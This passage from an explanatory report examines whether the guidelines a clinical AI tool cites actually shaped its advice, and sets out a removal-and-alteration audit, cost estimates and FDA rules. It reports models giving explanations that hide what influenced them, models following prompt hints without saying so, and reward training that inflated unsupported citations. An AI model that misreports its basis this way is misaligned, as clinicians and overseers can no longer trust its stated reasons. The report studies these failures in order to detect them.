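In the adviser task, ranking the named features by necessity and by sufficiency also gave different orders, with a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.35 depending on the model. Passages A and B would show the same disagreement, because neither is necessary but either is nearly enough alone. A model that names A as its reason could therefore be right about sufficiency but wrong about necessity. The cases were synthetic and not medical, so the percentages don't carry over to guidelines. The method would carry over, because a tester could ask a clinical tool to name its three most important passages and then test both those and the unnamed ones.

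### How a small model decides to add a citation

These experiments compare prompts with outputs. To trace the steps in between, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. They gave the model simple factual questions, each with one document that either contained the answer (Kampala is the capital of Uganda) or stated an unrelated fact in the same form. The prompt told the model to add a reference only if the document was relevant. Using activation patching, they copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence.

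Many components contributed to the decision. Corrupting certain single components removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single component rarely brought it back. An early step depended on whether the name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. Copying the internal values at that one word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citations may come from a fairly shallow matching process that runs alongside the writing of the answer.

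In the metformin case, matching of this kind could easily confuse passages A and C, which share a drug and a threshold.

The researchers could also change the citations with little effect on the answers. A 20% increase in the output of the components they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct. Weakening a smaller set of components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

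This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate, but it doesn't prove that the model answered without using the document. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not measure how much the two overlap. Their evidence on the answer's role is also mixed, because they describe late layers as assembling the citation decision at the same position in the text. Their main analysis covered one small model deciding whether to cite one document, whereas a clinical tool must choose among several.

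### Stated reasons and cited evidence in medicine

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) used 30 medical exam questions to compare each concept's measured effect on a model's answer with its role in the model's explanation. A concept could be a test result or the patient's demographics, for example. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on the paper's measure of faithfulness, where higher is better, with a 90% interval from 0.18 to 0.77. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both more capable, scored lower. Clinical tests tended to have large effects on the answers, but the explanations did not consistently reflect this. The models are now old, and 30 questions give only a rough estimate.

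*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three widely used closed models on medical questions. The written reasoning steps often did not causally affect the answer, and the models followed hints in the prompt without acknowledging them. In a small additional study, physicians judged whether the explanations were faithful, and laypeople judged whether they seemed trustworthy.

Removing a reasoning step differs from removing a guideline, because the model wrote the step itself and any guideline stays in the prompt when the step is deleted. Suppose a model writes "The label advises against starting below 45" and then "Do not start". Deleting the first sentence may change nothing, because the model still has passage A in its prompt or the rule in its weights. The results therefore cast doubt on the models' explanations but don't show that their sources lacked influence. The hints are closer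 to retrieved passages, since they are part of the prompt. A hint that changes the answer but doesn't appear in the explanation is like a passage that influences a recommendation without being cited.

Training can make medical citations better or worse. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search guidelines, drug data and research abstracts, list its evidence with references, and answer exam questions. They then used another language model to judge how many claims lacked a citation or cited text that did not support them.

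| Training | Correct answers | Claims uncited or unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Examples, then rewards for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Examples, then rewards that also require supported claims | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding correct answers alone improved accuracy but nearly doubled the share of faulty claims. Giving credit for a correct answer only if the cited text supported every claim, along with smaller rewards for good searching, cut that share to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy.

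These rates measure whether the cited passages support the claims, so a model could earn the full reward by answering from its weights and then citing passages that fit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces grounding in the evidence, not causal influence. In their one test of influence, they replaced the retrieved text with irrelevant content. Accuracy fell by 17 percentage points for the version trained to support its claims and by 5 points for the version rewarded only for correct answers.

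The training therefore seems to have made the evidence as a whole matter more, but the test can't show which cited passages mattered. Even after a fall of 17 points from about 75%, most answers would still be correct. Irrelevant text may also have disrupted a model trained to rely on evidence, much as off-topic passages made the model in Fasolino's experiment abstain.

Khan and Bhuyan found less harm from rewarding correct answers. They ran their planting test on three search models that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. Two had about the same rates as the original, and the third was 3 points higher on one dataset. In the medical study, 25.2% of claims from one of those two, Search-R1, were faulty, compared with 17.7% for the ordinary Qwen model with standard retrieval. The results could both be right, because the planting test measures how easily a reference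 moves from one passage to another, while Chen and colleagues counted claims without adequate support. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages, so the models could not run their own searches.

### Four combinations of support and influence

A cited passage may support the recommendation, influence it, do both, or do neither. Chen and colleagues give the trial example in the table, and the other examples are invented.

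| Supports the statement | Influenced the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A hospital's new protocol changes the antibiotic for urinary infections because of local resistance. The tool recommends the new antibiotic and cites the protocol. Without the protocol, it recommends the old one. |
| Yes | No | For a severe allergic reaction, the tool recommends injecting adrenaline into the thigh and cites a guideline that agrees. It took the advice from its weights and gives the same advice without the guideline. |
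| No | Yes | A passage advises stopping warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, five days before surgery. The tool applies the five days to apixaban, a different drug that patients usually stop later. Without the passage, it gives a shorter interval. |
| No | No | The tool recommends a heart drug and cites a trial for a 38% reduction in events. The trial found 14% for that outcome, and the 38% came from the model's weights. |

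The adrenaline and trial references are both post-rationalised. Wallat and colleagues would call the adrenaline reference correct and the trial reference wrong, because only the adrenaline guideline supports what the tool wrote.

Reading the sources would expose the errors about apixaban and the trial, but it couldn't distinguish the antibiotic reference from the adrenaline reference, because both sources support the advice. A removal test could distinguish those two, but removing the antibiotic protocol might change the advice as much as removing the warfarin passage. Even with both kinds of evidence, a reviewer could miss a passage that the model used, because the model might give the same advice without it from knowledge in its weights.

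### Whether support or influence matters more

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) treats citations as a way for readers to verify an answer. On this view, a model should cite the relevant sources even when their contents are already in its weights. Wallat and colleagues argue instead that if the answer came from the weights, a faithful model should either cite itself or omit the citation. Under their rule, the clinician would get the same advice on adrenaline but no source to check it against.

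For a decision about one patient, Buchmann and Gurevych seem to have the better argument. The clinician needs to know whether the advice is right, and a sound guideline that supports the advice is a reason to follow it, however the model arrived at it. A guideline's influence on the model is not enough, because a withdrawn guideline left in the library could both support and determine advice that is out of date.

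Support could also be much better. Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on questions with known evidence and examined the citations in each model's correct answers. When a single document held the answer, GPT-5.2 always cited it. When the answer depended on a chain of two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of them on average. The smallest models did far worse. In the earlier statin example, a tool that cited only the treatment for category 3 (passage G) would leave out the definition of that category (passage F).

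Better-supported advice may also be safer. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, their model's safety score on open-ended consultations rose only from 50.5 to 51.3 out of 100. When they required supported claims, it reached 64.5. A language model did the scoring, and the rewards also differed in other ways, so the gain is weaker evidence for the requirement's effect than its size suggests.

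Influence matters because of how people use references. Wallat and colleagues point out that medical documents are so complex that it is difficult even to check whether they support a claim, and few clinicians will read all the sources behind an answer with 33 references. Clinicians who don't read them trust that the tool based its advice on them, and that trust is misplaced if the citations are post-rationalised. Van Dort and Heuss cite research in which even misleading explanations increased people's trust in AI output.

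Whether a cited passage influenced the recommendation matters most when guidance changes. If the next edition of the adrenaline guideline revised the dose, a tool that takes the dose from its weights might give the old dose while citing the new edition. A clinician who checks the reference today finds nothing wrong because the two doses still match, so only an altered-passage test could reveal the weakness in advance.

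Clinicians should therefore see the references that support the recommendation, while the tool's maintainers also need to measure which references influenced it. The antibiotic protocol is a partial exception, because a clinician may trust the tool because it follows the hospital's own rules. Even so, printing only the references whose removal has a large effect would omit the adrenaline guideline and keep the warfarin passage.

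## Running the test on a clinical system

A hospital or developer that controls a tool's prompt can combine these tests into an audit. The audit described here uses 100 patient cases, each with eight retrieved passages, and runs every version of the prompt 20 times. It measures how often the tool's advice depends on the guidelines it retrieved and how often that advice would fail to reflect a change in them.

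### Choosing cases and decisions

Cases from the tool's own logs are better than invented ones because they contain the questions clinicians actually type, including vague ones that retrieve poor passages. A random sample shows how the tool behaves in ordinary use, but it may include few cases in which the guidance has recently changed. The auditor could draw 60 cases at random and add 40 in which a guideline changed in the past two years. The two sets need separate results, because an average over all 100 cases would not show how the tool performs in ordinary use or when guidance has changed.

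Collecting more opinions on one case is no substitute for testing more cases. In *CDTD-Agent*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 30 senior clinicians rate the recommendations that their diabetes tool, three general-purpose models and two doctors made for a single patient. As they acknowledge, using 30 raters added ratings but not cases, so the results apply only to that patient.

Before the first run, a clinician writes down the decision that matters in each case and the possible codes for it. For metformin, the codes are "start", "do not start" and "not enough information". Some cases need two codes, such as one for the drug and one for the dose, because removing a passage might change only the dose. Setting the codes in advance stops the auditor from searching the answers afterwards for any detail that changed.

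The clinician also names the guideline that should govern the case, then reads the eight passages without seeing the tool's answer. They group the passages that make the same recommendation and mark those irrelevant to the decision, which can serve as controls.

### Keeping the records

For each run, the auditor should save:

- the complete prompt, with the passages in order and the edition or date of each source document
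- the search results that did not reach the prompt, with their scores
- the model version, its settings and the date the developer last rebuilt the search index
- the full answer and its coded decision
- each clinician's grades, before any discussion between graders

None of this takes much space. At about 3 kilobytes per answer, 32,000 answers would fill roughly 100 megabytes.

Two published systems lack such records. CDTD-Agent searches a library of 12 textbooks, eight guidelines and 183 patient cases, and puts the five best fragments in the prompt. Its instructions require the model to cite the fragments behind its main recommendations. The 30 clinicians gave it 4.47 out of 5 for following the evidence, the highest score of the six sources. But Zhang and colleagues had not kept the ranked fragments, the internal prompts or the settings that control how the model picks tokens. They could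 not reliably reconstruct which fragments the model had received, so nobody can now run a removal test on the answer the clinicians rated. The library recorded the title and section of every fragment, but that shows only what the search could have returned.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full tool with its underlying model. The average rating for conventional drug treatment was 4.07 for the tool and 2.27 for the model alone. However, the model alone also lacked the separate specialist roles and the step that combines their advice, so the retrieved passages might account for all of the difference or very little. A no-passage baseline should remove only the passages and leave the rest of the system in place.

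*HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a prototype for liver disease that combines risk scores with text based on retrieved guidelines. During development, three liver specialists rated its reports and software scored the quality of the text. Tokatlı later withdrew these results because the individual answers and the raters' records no longer existed. The released code sends the model two passages of up to 800 characters each and an earlier version used six, but nothing shows which version, if either, was evaluated. The library was meant to hold only European and American liver guidelines, but it also contains other reference material.

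Enough records of HepDecide's risk models survived for Tokatlı to check one of them. She still had the saved model and could reconstruct its test data, so she could recalculate its original score. She also found that the developers had balanced the data by duplicating some patients before splitting it into training and test sets. The same patient could therefore appear in both sets, which could have inflated the score. Nobody can check whether the withdrawn text ratings had a similar flaw.

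### What a search usually returns

Knowing how many of the eight passages are likely to matter helps in planning the removals. The largest source of evidence is *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), in which 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgements about answers from GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Half of the 200 questions came from patients and half resembled US licensing exam questions. The search covered research abstracts, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia, and returned 16 passages per question. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported a statement that a correct answer must contain.

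| | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Essential statements that some passage supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The models also cited the passages poorly. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages and Llama cited 28%. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. GPT-4o averaged 2.6 irrelevant and 1.8 relevant citations per question. Citing a passage doesn't establish that it influenced the answer, though Kim and colleagues treat these figures as a measure of how well the models used the evidence.

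The comparison of answers with and without passages is more informative about influence. When passages were added, the share of answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and by one point from 39.5% for Llama. The experts agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, so the small differences deserve little weight.

Kim and colleagues separately analysed the essential statements for which the search had found a supporting passage and the model had cited it. GPT-4o covered 71.7% of these statements with the passages and 68.2% without them, so it could evidently supply most of them from its weights, even though it had cited supporting passages. The real gain may be smaller than 3.5 percentage points, because a model is more likely to cite a passage when it has written the matching statement. Selecting the cited statements therefore favours the answers written with passages.

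These results look worse than those of Vollmer and colleagues, who found that passages improved answers about oral cancer. Much of the difference probably comes from the libraries, because Vollmer and colleagues wrote their questions from the same guideline they searched. Better searching also helps. When Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the search query, Llama's accuracy on one set of medical exam questions was up to 12 points higher than without retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on the same set but nothing on three easier ones. Both models are old, and a current commercial tool may well search better.

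At the rate Kim and colleagues found, only about two of eight passages would be relevant, so an auditor can usually choose a control from the passages already in the prompt. The auditor should still choose carefully, because a passage that contains nothing essential can influence the answer if the model misapplies it.

### The runs and their cost

The next table lists the versions of the prompt for each case, assuming the clinician found two groups of passages that state the same recommendation. The auditor should alternate between the versions in case the model is updated during the test.

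| Version of the prompt | Purpose | Versions per case | Runs for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Reference for every comparison | 1 | 2,000 |
| Full prompt, second batch | Variation between identical prompts | 1 | 2,000 |
| No passages | What the model advises from its weights | 1 | 2,000 |
| One passage removed | Leave-one-out effects | 8 | 16,000 |
| One group removed | Effect of a repeated recommendation | 2 | 4,000 |
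| Unimportant passages removed, as many as in a group | Effect of a shorter prompt | 1 | 2,000 |
| Key passages altered | Whether the advice follows a changed rule | 1 | 2,000 |
| Key passages reworded | Effect of rewording alone | 1 | 2,000 |
| **Total** | | **16** | **32,000** |

If each answer takes ten seconds and the service handles 20 requests at once, 32,000 runs take about four and a half hours. Testing every combination of the eight passages would require 256 versions per case, or 512,000 runs in total, and would take about three days.

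Single removals account for half of the total runs, so it makes sense to reduce them first. If six of the eight passages seem unimportant, the auditor can remove all six in one version instead of testing six separate versions, which saves 10,000 runs. If the decision changes, the auditor then removes them one at a time. This shortcut can miss two passages that push the advice in opposite directions.

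The altered and reworded passages are most useful where removal has little effect and the model gives the same advice without any passages. If that applies to half of the cases, testing both versions only on those cases saves another 2,000 runs. Running the second batch of full prompts for only 20 cases saves 1,600 more, which brings the total to 18,400.

Whether to run fewer than 20 repeats depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose the auditor wants the average effect of removing the passages that state the tool's advice. Suppose also that the true effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that removal lowers the recommendation rate in a typical case from 90% to 70%. Real differences between cases then contribute 0.0625 to the variance of one case's estimated effect, and chance adds 0.015 with 20 repeats or 0.06 with five.

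| Design | 95% interval for the average effect | Runs for two versions of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, 20 repeats | ±0.055 | 4,000 |
| 100 cases, 5 repeats | ±0.069 | 1,000 |
| 400 cases, 5 repeats | ±0.034 | 4,000 |

Cutting the repeats from 20 to five eliminates three-quarters of the runs and makes the average only slightly less precise. Using those runs to test more cases makes the average more precise than it was with 20 repeats. But with five repeats, the interval for one such case is about ±0.48, so an auditor who wants to identify the individual cases that went wrong should keep at least 20.

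If the service returns token probabilities and the model outputs its decision code before its explanation, a single run can replace the 20 repeats. When the code comes last, its probability depends on the explanation before it, so the auditor still needs several runs, each with its own explanation. But putting the code first could change the model's advice, because the model then outputs its decision before working through the case in writing.

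The full prompt, the no-passage baseline, the group removals and the control are worth keeping in even the cheapest audit.

### Grading the changes and reporting intervals

Clinicians' time is likely to be scarcer than computing time. At two minutes per pair, grading 200 pairs of answers takes nearly seven hours. Some of the pairs, unlabeled, should contain two answers to the same full prompt. If clinicians find an important difference in 5% of those pairs and in 20% of the pairs where one prompt had a passage removed, the removal accounts for roughly 15 percentage points.

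At least two clinicians should grade some of the same pairs, because agreement depends heavily on the question. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Kim and colleagues found agreement of 0.93 for matching a citation to a passage but only 0.51 for whether a statement was correct. Specific questions, such as whether the dose changed, are therefore likely to work better than a general rating of quality.

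Agreement scores can also mislead. In the CDTD-Agent study, agreement between individual raters was 0.77 for conventional drug treatment and 0.05 for the diagnosis. The measure compares differences between recommendations with differences between raters, so it can be low when the recommendations are similar in quality. Average scores ranged from 1.37 to 4.07 for drug treatment, but only from 3.70 to 4.33 for the diagnosis. The low agreement on the diagnosis may partly mean that the six diagnoses were about equally good.

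If all 20 repeats give the same advice, the usual formula produces a confidence interval of zero width, although a true rate as low as 83% would be compatible with that result. An exact binomial interval avoids this. The full audit also includes 800 single removals, so about 40 would appear to have an effect even if none did. The auditor should retest any passage that appears to have an effect, using new runs, before reporting it.

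The final report may be clearer if it sorts the cases by what the maintainers should do about them. Here the auditor counts the advice as changed if its probability falls by at least 0.5. Twenty repeats are enough to detect a fall of that size, because the 95% interval is never much wider than ±0.31. The counts are invented.

| Result | Cases | What the maintainers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the passages that state the advice changes it | 38 | Check that these passages are current |
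| Removal doesn't change the advice, but altering the passages does | 37 | Keep the passages, even though their removal scores are low |
| Neither removal nor alteration changes the advice | 12 | Find out why the tool ignores the passages, and test again when the guidance changes |
| No retrieved passage states the advice | 13 | Check the search and the library |

The 12 cases in the third row are the most worrying because the tool might keep giving its current advice after a guideline changes. If the 100 cases are a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of such cases is about 7% to 20%.

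### Errors that the audit cannot find

A removal test can only test passages that the search returned. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 31% of questions had no relevant passage among the 16 retrieved, so removing passages could not have identified the missing guideline. The clinician therefore names the governing guideline before reading the passages. If it isn't among them, the auditor can add it to the prompt and run the case again. A change in the advice shows that the failed search affected the answer. Running this extra version for every case would add only 2,000 runs.

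An outdated guideline can score as high on a removal test as a current one. Removing either might lower the probability of the advice by 0.50. To catch an outdated guideline, the auditor has to compare the edition in the prompt with the professional society's latest edition. Tokatlı warns that someone must rebuild the search index when a society revises its guidance, or the system will keep citing superseded recommendations "with full confidence". Tokatlı also recommends that each hospital make someone responsible for the index.

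The test also doesn't show whether a recommendation is right. If a scanned protocol gives ten times the correct dose and the tool repeats it, the passage will have a large effect and the citation will match the text. A guideline can also be correct in general but wrong for a particular patient, for example because of an allergy left out of the question. A clinician has to judge the advice in the original answers, separately from grading how much it changed when passages were removed.

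### What US regulators require

In the United States, a tool's legal status as a medical device can depend on whether it lets clinicians check its reasoning. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software from that category, and so from the FDA's requirements for devices. The FDA explains the exemption in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it published on 6 January 2026 to replace the 2022 version and reissued on 29 January.

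Software must meet four criteria to qualify, as the FDA (2026) sets out:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

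One of the agency's examples closely resembles the metformin case. Software that recommends how to use a prescription drug in a way consistent with the drug's current FDA-approved label can qualify if it also meets the fourth criterion.

For that criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify their sources, for example by giving the date or version of a guideline. They should also describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should show relevant facts about the patient and note any that are missing, and the agency adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to that patient helps clinicians. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation.

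None of these recommendations requires a developer to measure whether a source influenced the output. The criterion may imply such evidence, depending on what "basis" means. In older software, a programmer turns a guideline into explicit rules, so the guideline on the screen is also the source of the advice. With a language model, the label can support the metformin advice even if it did not influence that advice.

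The criterion's purpose supports reading "basis" as justification, since a clinician who can check the advice against the current label doesn't have to rely on the tool. The passage about how the software applied its logic fits the other reading better. It suggests that the clinician should see how the software reached the recommendation, which a post-rationalised citation would misrepresent. Developers can probably meet the criterion without removal tests, but those who claim that a guideline produced the advice should have evidence that it influenced the advice.

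The latest revision moves further away from such evidence. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, a legal summary of the changes, the FDA relaxed the disclosure requirements for developers under the fourth criterion. A summary of the general approach is now enough if it lets the intended user understand the basis of the recommendation.

The FDA is still working out its policy for generative AI that does count as a device. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper would rate risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received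 hundreds of comments.

The two proposed measures of risk suggest where removal tests would be most worthwhile. When a tool orders a drug itself, no clinician checks the reference first, so the developer has more reason to show that the tool follows the current guideline.

### What to show a clinician

One option is to let clinicians remove evidence themselves. *MED-COPILOT* (Chen, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that draws on guidelines and records of similar patients. Users can switch off either source, and the system then answers again from a new prompt.

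Their benchmark results show why switching off only one source can be misleading. With both sources, GPT-4.1-mini answered 97.1% of a set of clinical questions correctly. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points without the guidelines, by 1.9 points without the patient records and by 10.3 points without either. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the two separate drops, as it did for passages A and B, so a clinician who switched off one source at a time would underestimate their combined effect. The clinician would also see only one answer per setting, and the advice could differ between settings by chance alone.

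The prototype also highlights details of a similar patient's record in yellow or red to show how closely each detail matches the question. Chen and colleagues caution that the colours don't indicate causal importance, but a busy reader could easily take red to mean that the detail determined the advice. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested the interface with clinicians.

Showing removal scores beside each reference would have a similar problem. A clinician might doubt correct advice after seeing 0.02 next to a sound guideline on adrenaline, or be reassured by 0.50 next to a withdrawn one. It seems better to show the sentence that supports the recommendation, the edition it came from and the patient facts that make it apply. For metformin, that would be the label's advice for an eGFR between 30 and 45, the label's date and the patient's eGFR of 38.

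Some audit results could still help at the bedside if the tool displayed them as plain warnings, such as that none of the retrieved passages supports its advice, or that its advice did not reliably follow changes to the retrieved guideline in tests. Either warning gives the clinician a specific reason to look up the current rule.

Too many warnings would defeat their purpose. The FDA advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the user. It also describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss something the computer did not mention. More references might make this bias worse if they increase trust without prompting anyone to read them.

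The agency notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. One such test could give clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations, all with genuine references, and randomly assign half of the clinicians to see the warnings. If the warnings are useful, the clinicians who see them should reject more of the incorrect recommendations than the other clinicians do, without rejecting more of the correct ones.
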